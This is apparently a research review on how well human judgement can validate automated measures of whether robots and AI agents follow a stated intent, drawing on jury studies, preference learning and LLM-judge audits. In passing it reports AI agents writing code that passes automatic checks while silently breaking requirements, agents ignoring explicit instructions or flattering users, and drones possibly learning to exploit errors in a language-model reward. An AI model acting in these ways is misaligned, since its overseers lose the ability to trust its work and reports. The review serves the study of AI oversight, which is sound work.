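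Very large awards also weaken the correlation. Other researchers had found that the logarithms of real awards are fairly predictable. Sunstein and colleagues agreed, but replied that companies pay dollars, not logarithms of dollars. That is a good point about the law, but it matters less for studying judgement.

Although agreement on the 0-to-6 scales was high, Sunstein and colleagues note that people agreed more about how to rank the cases than about the absolute ratings. Women, for example, ranked the cases almost exactly as men did but rated the behaviour about half a point more outrageous. There is also no independent standard for outrage to check the ratings against, so the agreement is evidence that they are reliable, but not that they are valid.

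### Replication and criticism of the damages study

A later book by some of the same researchers, *Punitive Damages*, reports experiments with more than 600 mock juries and over 8,000 people. Jurors again tended to agree in their moral judgements and disagree about dollar amounts. The simulated verdicts were less successful, because the median juror was a poor guide to what a group decided after discussion in a study of about 3,000 people described in *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024). Discussion pushed dollar awards up, and in 27 percent of cases the group awarded at least as much as its most severe member had wanted beforehand. Collecting answers separately and combining them without discussion is therefore a better way to get a typical judgement of departure.

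Exxon, the defendant in a punitive damages case over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for the original study, and the findings suited defendants. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, accused the research programme of error and overreaching. Evidence from real trials also counts against those findings. *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010) reports that the size of the compensatory award explains punitive awards well, and concludes that the data don't support the concern that punitive awards are unpredictable.

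Real juries may be more predictable than jurors in the experiment because they have a useful reference point, which would reconcile the two findings. In a real trial, the compensatory award varies with the harm. In the experiment, it was $200,000 in every case, so jurors couldn't use it to tell a serious case from a mild one. But a reference point can also mislead jurors. Sunstein and colleagues mention evidence that jurors award more when the plaintiff asks for more.

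### What makes the numbers more orderly

Deliberately giving people a reference point also helps. Sunstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Saks and others on damages for pain and suffering. When people were told the average award for similar injuries, the range of most awards, or a few examples, their own awards varied much less. According to Sunstein, people also agree much better about the brightness of lights or the loudness of noises once they have a modulus, a reference stimulus with a number already assigned to it.

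Comparison has a similar effect on bounded scales. Each participant in the damages study judged one case alone before seeing the other nine. People tended to rate an isolated case near the middle of the scale. Once they could compare cases, they rated serious ones as more serious and mild ones as milder. If an experiment showed people one path at a time, a rating near the middle could mean that the path departed moderately from the stated intent, or only that the person had nothing to compare it with.

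Using more judges raised agreement on dollar amounts from 0.42 to 0.80, nearly as high as 12 people reached on the bounded scales. But adding judges can't correct an error that most of them share.

### From sounds and damages to paths

The findings about how people use a response scale are the most likely to carry over to departure from an intent. Reference points, the range of options and the surrounding items affected judgements of sounds, gambles, CD players and lawsuits, and there is little reason to expect judgements of paths to be different. An experimenter could reduce these effects by showing the paths side by side and asking judges to place them on a scale from 0, a path that does everything the instruction asks, to 100, the worst path available.

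The research on lights, tones and lines applies to single objectives that people can see on the map, such as length. It provides little evidence about combining objectives, because participants didn't have to weigh a tone's loudness against its duration. The research on choice and pricing does involve trade-offs, but participants used their own values, whereas people judging a departure are supposed to apply someone else's. They could misread the instruction, forget part of it or let their own preferences affect their judgment, and none of these experiments measured such errors.

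Fixing the ends of the scale wouldn't settle how to weigh detour against exposure either. If two judges scored the same path 30 and 60, the experimenter could also ask each how long a detour they would accept to reduce exposure by a metre. The answers would help show whether the judges weighed the two differently.

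## How well do people grade the behaviour of robots and AI agents?

People usually grade a robot or AI agent that follows an intent higher than one that doesn't, provided they can see the difference. There is much less evidence that they grade a large departure lower than a moderate one. When nothing draws attention to a departure, many people miss it.

### Working out a goal from a path

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested how people work out what an agent is trying to do. In the first of its three experiments, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused before the dot reached a goal. Participants picked the goal they thought most likely, then rated how likely the others were relative to it, on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely".

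Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with a Bayesian model, which works backwards from the path to the goal:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how probable the goal was before the dot moved. The model assumes that agents usually move efficiently towards their goals but sometimes make mistakes, so a path is more probable under a goal that it approaches directly. The model then rescales the results so that the goals' probabilities add up to 1.

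The researchers tested three versions of the model and a simple rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards. In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw example paths and rated which of two new paths the same dot was more likely to take. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and people's average ratings.

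| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: next path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version in each experiment closely matched people's ratings averaged over all participants, but it would probably match a single observer's ratings less well. A high correlation also doesn't show that people reason as the model does. In the first experiment, for example, the last-step rule had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings because it disagreed badly with them on only a few trials.

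Someone could infer an agent's goals perfectly without ever judging how far its path departs from them. Suppose every metre of detour halves a path's probability, and goals A and B were equally likely beforehand. If the agent takes the shortest path to A, and that path would be a 4-metre detour on the way to B, then A is 16 times as probable as B, or 94 percent against 6 percent. If the agent instead takes a path that is a 20-metre detour for A and a 24-metre detour for B, the odds are still 16 to 1, although this path is a much worse way to reach A.

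The third experiment came closer to testing whether people can judge how large a departure is. The farther the example paths bent away from the shortest route, the more readily people concluded that the dot was making a stop on the way. But they used the size of the detour to infer a second goal, whereas an operator who has told a robot where to go already knows the goal and wants to know how much the detour matters.

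### Systems that follow, ignore or oppose a strategy

Few studies vary alignment on purpose. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) did so with the board game Risk, in which players place and move troops to conquer a map. Eighteen people described a strategy in their own words, and a system turned it into moves. The system followed the strategy in one mode, ignored it and played only to win in another, and deliberately worked against it in the third. Each participant rated all three modes for alignment on a seven-point scale.

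| Modes compared | p-value | Difference in ratings (Cohen's d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed and ignored | below 0.00001 | 2.19 |
| Followed and opposed | 0.0011 | 1.67 |
| Ignored and opposed | 0.814 | −0.43 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and anything above 0.8 counts as large. Participants clearly distinguished the system that followed their strategy from the other two, but they didn't distinguish the system that ignored it from the one that opposed it. The minus sign means the opposing system got slightly better ratings than the ignoring one, assuming the paper's appendix numbers the modes in the same order as its main text. Ratings of trust, transparency and usability showed the same pattern.

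With 18 people, the study could have missed a modest difference. Each person rated all three modes, but the statistical tests treated the 54 ratings as if they came from 54 people, which usually makes a test less sensitive. A test that accounted for this might find a difference between the two lower modes, but it would hardly reverse the order of the averages.

It is also possible that the two lower modes departed from the strategy by similar amounts. A system that plays only to win can depart from a player's plan as much as one that is designed to. Elsewhere in the paper, Alrashedy and colleagues measure departure by how many troops someone would have to move, and how far, to turn the system's placement into the one the player wanted. The user study doesn't report this distance for the three modes, so its results can't show whether participants missed a difference or there wasn't one.

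### Choices, sliders and regret

Developers also collect judgements of behaviour to train robots and language models, usually by showing someone two examples and asking which is better. A program then fits a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, so that the preferred examples tend to score higher. These choices are easy to make, but each one gives at most one bit of information and doesn't show how much better the preferred example was.

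Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice with a slider. It ran from −1 (a strong preference for one path) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (a strong preference for the other). They assumed that a person who made no errors would set it to

slider = (reward of P − reward of Q) / β

with anything beyond −1 or 1 cut off at the end of the scale. P and Q are the two paths, and β is the difference in reward that this person would call a strong preference. Two people with different values of β would put the slider in different places for the same pair of paths, so the program estimates β for each person along with the reward function. This deals with the problem that jurors had with dollars.

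The researchers tested the slider on a robot that served drinks, with 18 people in one experiment and 14 in another. Participants answered ten questions with the slider and ten by choosing between the two paths, with an "about equal" option. The program predicted people's later answers significantly better after learning from the slider answers than from the choices. In the main analysis, people also gave those later answers with the slider, which may have favoured that method.

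People found choices slightly but consistently easier than the slider, and they didn't rate the slider as more expressive. Their ratings of the paths that the robot learned from each method didn't differ significantly. One likely reason is that information about degree improves the robot's weights for the objectives, but a robot with somewhat inaccurate weights can still select the same best path.

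The slider answers were noisy as well. After pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the typical error at 0.35, which is over a sixth of the slider's length. If errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of the answers miss by more than that. The main simulations, in which sliders also did better than choices, assumed a typical error of only 0.1.

Another question is what people respond to when they choose between two pieces of behaviour. Many training methods assume that they add up the rewards within each piece. Knox and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which is that people respond to regret, or how much worse the agent did than it could have done. When actions have predictable results,

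regret = best total available at the start − (reward so far + best total still available at the end)

Their example has two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, while the other escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The first car's total is still 0, but the best total it can reach has fallen from 0 to −100, so its regret is 100. The second car got −5, which was the best it could have done, so its regret is 0. The first car has the higher total reward so far, but the second has the lower regret, and most people would probably also judge the second to be better.

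Regret measures how far behaviour departs from the best possible behaviour, not from an instruction. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes regret as the better model of true human preferences. If so, people are sensitive to departures when they choose between two examples, but their choices show only which departure seemed smaller.

According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the two models make the same predictions for complete paths from the same start, as long as actions have predictable results. The distinction would therefore hardly matter for the finished paths that Shaikh and Goodrich showed people, but it would matter more to an operator judging an unfinished run.

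### When the same people both rate and compare

Studies of ratings and comparisons often use different people or material, which makes the two methods hard to compare. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts rate and compare the same paintings. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts and 50 paintings per category. The experts rated each painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and coloration, and compared pairs of paintings on each quality. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

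The experts agreed more when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

The design favoured comparisons. There were about 12 times as many comparisons as scores, and experts who spread 50 paintings over five scores had to give each score to ten paintings on average. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons were still more reliable when the number of judgements was equal. The result concerns only reliability, because there is no independent standard for which painting has the better composition.

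Comparisons also had a weakness, because they didn't fix the scale. When the researchers used two statistical methods to turn comparisons alone into scores from 1 to 5, the two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.28 points. The difference fell to 0.16 points when they anchored the scores to paintings that the experts had rated very similarly. An experimenter could do the same with paths, using comparisons for the order and a few agreed ratings to fix the scale.

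High agreement on comparisons can also mean that the pairs were easy. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight annotators who compared captioned images agreed with one another 95 percent of the time on average. The paper attributes this partly to large differences in quality within pairs. Testing only such pairs would reveal little about how people order paths that depart from the intent by similar amounts.

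One person's ratings can be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar items rated by the same annotator. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of conversations with chatbots, annotators were inconsistent in 55 percent of about 44,000 such pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the figure was about 36 percent. The paper suggests that rating a whole conversation involves more considerations than rating the harm of one prompt. Rating how far an agent departed from an instruction with several objectives would probably be more like rating a conversation.

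The PRISM figure stayed between 54 and 55 percent under a stricter definition of "similar". It should have fallen if the problem was that the items in a pair differed too much. The ratings may therefore be very noisy, although the similarity measure could also have missed what people cared about.

Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bansal and others, in which ratings and rankings disagreed on a substantial fraction of items, even when the same annotators gave both.

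### The argument that training needs degrees

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons can't be enough for training, however accurate they are. In their proof, one language model gives the better answer to one prompt, and a second model gives the better answer to another. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Since their comparisons of the answers are identical, a program given only those comparisons has to choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

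The same reasoning applies to path-planning software. Suppose planner X exposes a robot to enemies for 1 metre less than planner Y on each of two maps, but for 50 metres more on a third. X does better on two of the three maps, but most operators who asked for stealth would want Y.

Thurstone's method might solve this problem, because it infers distances from how often people prefer one option to another. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers an answer without dangerous medical advice, so the two preferences would look equally strong. Most training data also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so these frequencies can't be calculated.

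Five labelers said how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. They said this took 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing the better answer. Dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation removed differences in how generous the labelers were.

To test whether the amounts help, the researchers used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model is better overall. A training method that used the amounts selected the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, while a method that used only comparisons did so in 83 percent.

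The two methods selected the same model in 353 of the 401 cases (88 percent). In the other 48, the method with amounts selected a model at least as good as the alternative 44 times, and the method with comparisons did so 16 times. (These add up to more than 48 because labelers sometimes considered both models equally good.) Knowing the amounts therefore rarely changed which model was selected, but it usually led to a better one when it did.

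This is some of the best evidence that people can express degrees in a useful way. But the labelers were judging their own preferences, and their ratings were compared with their own overall choices. The experiment shows that the degrees people gave fit their other judgements, but it can't show that those degrees would be accurate if someone else had stated the intent. Similarly, the proof establishes that a training program needs information about degree, but not that people can supply it accurately.

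### Checking what an agent did

In all the studies so far, someone showed the judge the relevant behaviour. A person who supervises an agent first has to notice that something went wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people do. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and had an AI agent write the code. In two of the tasks, the code broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case, but passed the automatic checks. Participants had a written list of all the requirements, and the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

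Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second. The rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. People readily noticed faulty code when the automatic checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

Participants were almost as confident when their code failed the requirements as when it met them, so their confidence was of little use as a warning. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements, which is close to rating its alignment with an instruction. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had left a silent defect in place. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

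Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Across participants, higher thoroughness ratings weren't associated with significantly more time or tests. The numbers people gave for sounds and lawsuits were just as hard to compare from one person to another.

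Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall benefit from having seen a visible failure earlier.

Watching an agent as it works brings other difficulties. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. They often stopped a task when the agent did something they didn't expect, and this caution helped. But eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen said they had to infer the intent behind the agent's choices, the task that Baker and colleagues studied with dots in a maze.

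Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on judging the size of a departure, in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They identified 23 types of failure from Reddit posts about AI agents. Two of the most common were ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0 percent of reported failures) and departing from an expected course, such as an approved plan (11.5 percent). They then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and rate, from 1 to 5, how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Each person rated five types, so each type received 14 to 17 ratings.

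Severity ratings differed significantly between types of failure, so people at least didn't treat all departures as equally bad. The more serious a type seemed, the harder people thought it would be to notice. If they are right, serious departures will be underrepresented in users' reports. People may also have rated a failure as more serious because it seemed easy to miss.

These are opinions about written scenarios, with no independent measure of harm and no test of whether people would notice in practice. Memory is also a poor guide. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure before showing them any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one that fitted the definition. No one mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 81 percent of those who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it.

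People's overall impression of an agent can also be too favourable. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people helped to build AI agents to represent them in decisions about household energy. Most came to feel their agent represented them well. But when people and agents separately answered questions about five energy scenarios, their answers matched only some of the time, and the agents' answers were more decisive and more alike than the people's. Some of the mismatch may come from people changing their minds, since few have settled views on energy tariffs.

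Comparing many answers can reveal a departure that no single answer shows. Each participant worked on only one agent, so they couldn't have known that the 12 agents were too alike. Fell discovered this only by comparing the agents' answers with those of the whole group.

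## When can human judgement validate an automated measure of intent alignment?

Checking an automated measure against human judgement is circular when that judgement is in doubt. For example, most participants reversed the metric's order for the two lowest-ranked paths on map 1, but their rankings alone couldn't show whether they or the metric were wrong.

Avoiding circular reasoning requires evidence from outside the comparison between human judgement and the automated measure, such as the measured length of the part of each path that is in enemy view, or participants' answers after they have seen those lengths. How much of this evidence a researcher needs depends on what the measure is for.

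### Selectors, rankers and gauges

An automated measure can be used as a selector, which finds the option that best fits the intent; a ranker, which orders all the options; or a gauge, which measures how large a departure is. Validating each use requires different evidence from people.

| Job | Example | What people should judge | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selector | A planner sends the robot along the best path | Which path is best, including on maps with a close runner-up | How often the choices match, compared with chance |
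| Ranker | A planner offers the next-best paths when the first is blocked | Every pair of paths, including pairs near the bottom | Share of pairs in the same order, separately for the top and the bottom |
| Gauge | A robot stops to ask when the departure is too large | The size of each departure, or whether to stop | Size of the errors, or the numbers of missed and needless stops |

A measure can rank paths correctly and still give inaccurate values. Suppose three paths have intent threshold margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the robot stops at any margin above 0.3. Squaring the margins gives 0.04, 0.25 and 0.81. The order is the same, but the robot now stops for one path instead of two. A ranking experiment would give both versions of the measure the same score, however many people took part.

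A measure that only triggers an alarm can be less precise, because it only has to put each path on the right side of the alarm limit. Mistaking a departure of 0.8 for one of 0.9 does no harm if the robot should stop for both. A researcher can validate such an alarm by asking people whether they would stop the robot, without asking them for numbers. People may set the limit in different places, so the researcher has to compare the alarm with each person's answers separately.

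By these standards, the path-ranking experiment supports the margin as a selector, at least on maps where one path clearly fits best. The evidence for the margin as a ranker is weaker, and the experiment didn't test the margin as a gauge.

### How unreliable judges limit the correlation

Even a perfect measure will correlate poorly with people whose answers contain a lot of random error. The standard formula is

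observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judges × reliability of the measure)

Software that always gives the same path the same score has a reliability of 1, so its correlation with human judgements can be no higher than the square root of the judges' reliability. If a single judge has a reliability of 0.4, the limit is √0.4, or about 0.63.

Averaging over several judges raises the limit. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n judges, each with reliability r:

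reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 47 judges each have a reliability of 0.4, their average rating has a reliability of 18.8 / 19.4, or 0.97. This raises the limit on the automated measure's expected correlation with human judgement from 0.63 for a single judge to 0.98 for the average, although each judge is as unreliable as before.

The published averages from the path-ranking experiment are enough to estimate its participants' reliability. If everyone had given identical rankings, the 36 average ranks would have a variance of 1.25, the variance of the numbers 1 to 4. If everyone had ranked at random, the averages would all be close to 2.5, with a variance of about 0.03. The actual variance is 0.75, which implies a reliability of about 0.59 for a single participant.

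| | One participant | Average of 47 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated reliability | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Highest possible correlation with any metric | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Observed correlation with the margin | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Observed correlation divided by the highest possible | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Individuals' correlation with the margin, 0.71, is well below 1 mainly because people disagree with each other. Even a metric that matched the group's shared view exactly would raise it by only about 0.06. The last row suggests that the margin matches that shared view closely but not perfectly.

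This correction accounts only for random error, not for mistakes that people share. The reliability is also specific to these paths. Paths that are easier to tell apart would raise it, and would probably raise the correlation with the metric too.

### What translation researchers learned from very bad systems

Easy comparisons can make a metric look more reliable than it is, as researchers found in machine translation. For years, they judged a metric mainly by how well its scores correlated with average human scores across competing translation systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few outlying systems could inflate this correlation. A metric could score well because it gave a low score to one very bad system, even if it was of little use for comparing the good ones.

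A single outlying system can greatly increase the correlation between metric scores and human scores. For example, if the two sets of scores are uncorrelated across nine systems and each has a standard deviation of 1, adding a tenth system 5 points below the others' average on both scales raises the correlation from 0 to 0.71. The metric still can't order the first nine systems.

Mathur and colleagues recommended removing outliers before calculating the correlation. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, instead counted the pairs of systems that a metric and people put in the same order. In the example, a metric that is right about the tenth system and guesses about the rest would get 27 of the 45 pairs right on average, or 60 percent. Pure guessing would get 50 percent, so the count shows the metric's weakness much more clearly than the correlation does.

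Counting the pairs of systems that a metric and people rank in the same order gives a near-tie the same weight as an obvious difference. To address this, the annual competition for machine translation metrics adopted soft pairwise accuracy in 2024. For each pair, the method compares how strongly the human scores and the metric scores favour one system. If a statistical test gives 0.95 in favour of the first system from the human scores but only 0.55 from the metric scores, the difference is 0.40, so the metric gets 0.60 of a point for that pair. For scores of individual translations, researchers also give a metric credit for predicting a tie when people gave two translations equal scores.

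The easy comparison in the path-ranking experiment was at the top of the order, so a researcher testing the margin as a ranker should report results for the lower pairs separately. Credit for ties would also matter, because every path that satisfies the intent has a margin of 0. But none of these methods tests whether the margin works as a gauge of how far a path departs from the intent. Even soft pairwise accuracy compares how certain a difference is rather than how large it is, and with enough data a tiny difference can be nearly certain.

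### An audit of a judge for camera movements

Many automated measures for agents now use a language model to judge, from a text or video record of a run, whether the agent did what the user asked. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIME*, used one to evaluate robots that move a camera in response to instructions such as "Look at the ceiling area above the bed in front of you." A run counted as a success if Google's Gemini model accepted at least one view along the way. For instructions to approach an object, the camera also had to come within a set distance of it.

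To audit Gemini, people labelled 450 runs as successes or failures, and they agreed with it on 91.3 percent. Agreement was 98.0 percent for approaching an object, 90.7 percent for exploring and 85.3 percent for changing the viewpoint. Sun and colleagues explain that the lower figures arise because many views partly satisfy an instruction, so there is no sharp boundary between success and failure.

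The 91.3 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most runs failed and a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with people 78 percent of the time. The published percentages imply that Gemini accepted 126 runs, of which people rejected 34 (27 percent), and that it rejected only five runs that people accepted. Someone using Gemini to decide which runs need no further review would miss about a tenth of the failures.

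Sun and colleagues also had three other models judge the same five camera-moving methods on all 425 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each method succeeded, according to each judge.

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 47.8 | 52.0 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| VG-AVS | 24.5 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 50.4 |
| JanusVLN | 21.9 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 54.1 |
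| Uni-NaVid | 11.8 | 15.1 | 49.6 | 46.1 |
| VLMnav | 4.0 | 6.1 | 29.9 | 36.0 |

All four judges rank LIME first, so any of them could be used to pick the best method here. Gemini ranks VG-AVS second and the others rank JanusVLN second, though the gap between the two is small for Gemini and tiny for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges disagree far more about how large the differences between methods are. LIME succeeds about 12 times as often as VLMnav by Gemini's verdicts, but only twice as often by the larger Qwen model's. LIME leads by at least 15 points, so the judges might not agree on the best method if the competitors were closer.

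### Most checks test only success or failure

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, ran a larger check on agents that operate phones. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs as successes or failures, with two to four people on each run. They agreed 88.4 percent of the time and settled the remaining cases by discussion. The researchers then tested 30 automated judges, each pairing one of six judging methods with one of five language models. The judges matched the final labels on 76 to 91 percent of runs.

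The best judge agreed with the final labels more often than two people agreed with each other. This can happen because a label that several people have discussed is probably more reliable than one person's first answer, just as an average of several answers is. The higher agreement doesn't show that the judge is better than people at recognising success.

The phone study also tested how well the judges ranked agents. More accurate judges tended to produce rankings closer to the one based on human labels, with a correlation of 0.89. Precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, did not correlate with ranking quality. A likely reason is that a judge can be too lenient with every agent and still rank them correctly, though the same leniency would be a serious fault in a judge used as an alarm.

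Lenient judges also tended to miss departures in how an agent did a task. Of 78 runs that almost all the judging methods got wrong when using one of the language models, 27 involved an overlooked constraint, such as a request for the "nearest" parking lot. An agent that finds a more distant lot appears to have done the task. A check of overall accuracy alone could miss this weakness if few test instructions contain such constraints.

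Other benchmarks label more than success but still use yes-or-no answers. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), six experts also recorded whether a web agent's actions could have had unintended side effects and whether it got stuck repeating itself. Side effects are a kind of departure from intent, but this label would not distinguish a stray click from a deleted mailbox. *AgentRewardBench* tested automated judges mainly on whether they agreed with the experts about success.

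The usefulness of such labels also depends on whether several people judge the same runs. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.89 between an automated judge and people on whether phone agents met individual criteria. But its two annotators each judged a different 50 runs, so nobody can calculate how well they agreed. A second automated judge agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.91, which is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

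*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) has a better design for this purpose. Its labels were also pass or fail, but three experts each labelled the same 100 runs, using exactly the information the judge had and without seeing its verdicts. A researcher can therefore check whether the judge agrees with each expert about as well as the experts agree with each other.

Ambiguous runs need particular care because they are often the ones that partly satisfy an intent. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 after counting ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge. If a person finds 10 of 40 cases ambiguous and agrees with the judge on 24 of the other 30, this rule raises agreement from 80 to 85 percent without any new evidence. Judges can also misjudge partial progress. According to *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that accepts a criterion when a single screenshot shows evidence for it can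 give an agent too much credit.

### Checks on measures of degree

A few researchers have asked people to judge more than whether an agent succeeded or failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each. For every step an agent took, people marked which subgoal the agent was aiming at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Two people working independently agreed very closely on completion (a kappa of 0.94) and slightly less closely on progress (0.87).

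The best automated judge did much worse on progress. The table uses F1, which penalises both false positives and false negatives and has a maximum of 100. The human figures compare one person's labels with another's.

| What the judge had to decide | Human F1 | Best judge's F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did this step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Did this step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |

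Reasonable people can disagree about whether a step counts as progress. For example, an agent might add a feature to a program but also introduce a bug.

*OSWorld-Pro* also tests an automated measure. The judge estimated what share of a task's subgoals the agent had completed and was off by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for a second person. Both errors are small, but the share of subgoals measures how far an agent got, and it weights every subgoal equally. An agent could complete all of them and still do the task in a way the user had ruled out.

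The Intent Alignment Score is meant to measure how far a drone's path departs from its stated intent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Precise Intent-Aligned VLA Aerial Navigation via Expert-Guided GRPO*, had a language model score how well a flight followed a detailed instruction, for example to pass left of one object and right of the next. They compared its scores with those of certified drone pilots on 10,000 flights, and counted a score as agreeing if it was within a set tolerance of the pilots' average.

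This is the right kind of comparison for a gauge, but the paper calls the agreement rate "high" without giving the rate or the tolerance. The tolerance matters because, on a scale from 0 to 10 with a tolerance of 2, a program that gave every flight a 5 would agree with every average from 3 to 7. Averaging can also hide disagreement between pilots. If two pilots gave a flight 2 and 8, a score of 5 would match their average exactly.

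Chen and colleagues report that their training method improved intent alignment by 60.9 percent, from an average score of 4.50 to 7.24. That percentage assumes a ratio scale, on which zero means no alignment. If the lowest possible score were 1, the increase measured from there would be 78 percent. The language model also supplied the reward during training, so the drones may have learned to exploit its errors. To rule this out, pilots would need to score the finished system's flights without knowing which system flew them.

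Some measures of alignment have no reported human check. *Intent-aligned Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance via Reasoning Models* (Takubo and D'Amico, 2026) represents a spacecraft operator's intent as an ordered list of four priorities: fuel, time, observation and safety margin. A trajectory gets full credit if it beats three alternatives on both of the top two priorities. The paper's system achieved this in 18.0 percent of 500 scenarios, compared with 13.0 percent when it chose its manoeuvres at random from the feasible ones. Fuel use can be compared without a human judge, but only people can say whether the scoring rule reflects what an operator means by the list. For example, the rule gives full credit to a trajectory that wins narrowly on both priorities, but not to one that wins by a wide margin on the first and loses narrowly on the second.

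Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, used a yes-or-no intent judge to check whether messages from simulated airline customers still served the customer's assigned goal. The judge rejected 28.1 percent of the original messages and 25.3 percent of those rewritten by their method. Nakash and colleagues inspected a sample of the verdicts and found them consistent with their own judgement, but they give no agreement rate. The two sets each contain more than 700 messages and differ by only 21 rejections, so a slight bias in the judge towards one style of message could have produced the difference.

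### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Researchers often settle disagreements between annotators by discussion or majority vote before they test an automated judge. This makes sense if one annotator missed something. But when an instruction has several reasonable readings, settling the disagreement removes the evidence of those readings, and the judge gets no credit for agreeing with the minority.

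*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the judge with each person in turn. With three or more annotators, a researcher leaves out one at a time and checks whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others. The judge passes if, with some allowance for its lower cost, it does at least as well as the person in half or more of the comparisons. The test shows whether the judge could replace one of the annotators, but it doesn't show whether the annotators are right.

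Another approach is to ask annotators to mark every answer they consider reasonable, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) recommends. Suppose two people both think that a camera view only partly satisfies an instruction. If they have to choose one answer, one may call it a success and the other a failure, so they appear to disagree. If they can mark both answers, their labels will show that they agree the case is borderline. An automated judge that accepts the view should then lose no points for it.

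When a departure is a matter of degree, an experimenter could ask an operator for a range. The operator might say that a path departs by 20 to 35 on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 30 from the automated measure would be consistent with this answer, but 60 would not.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

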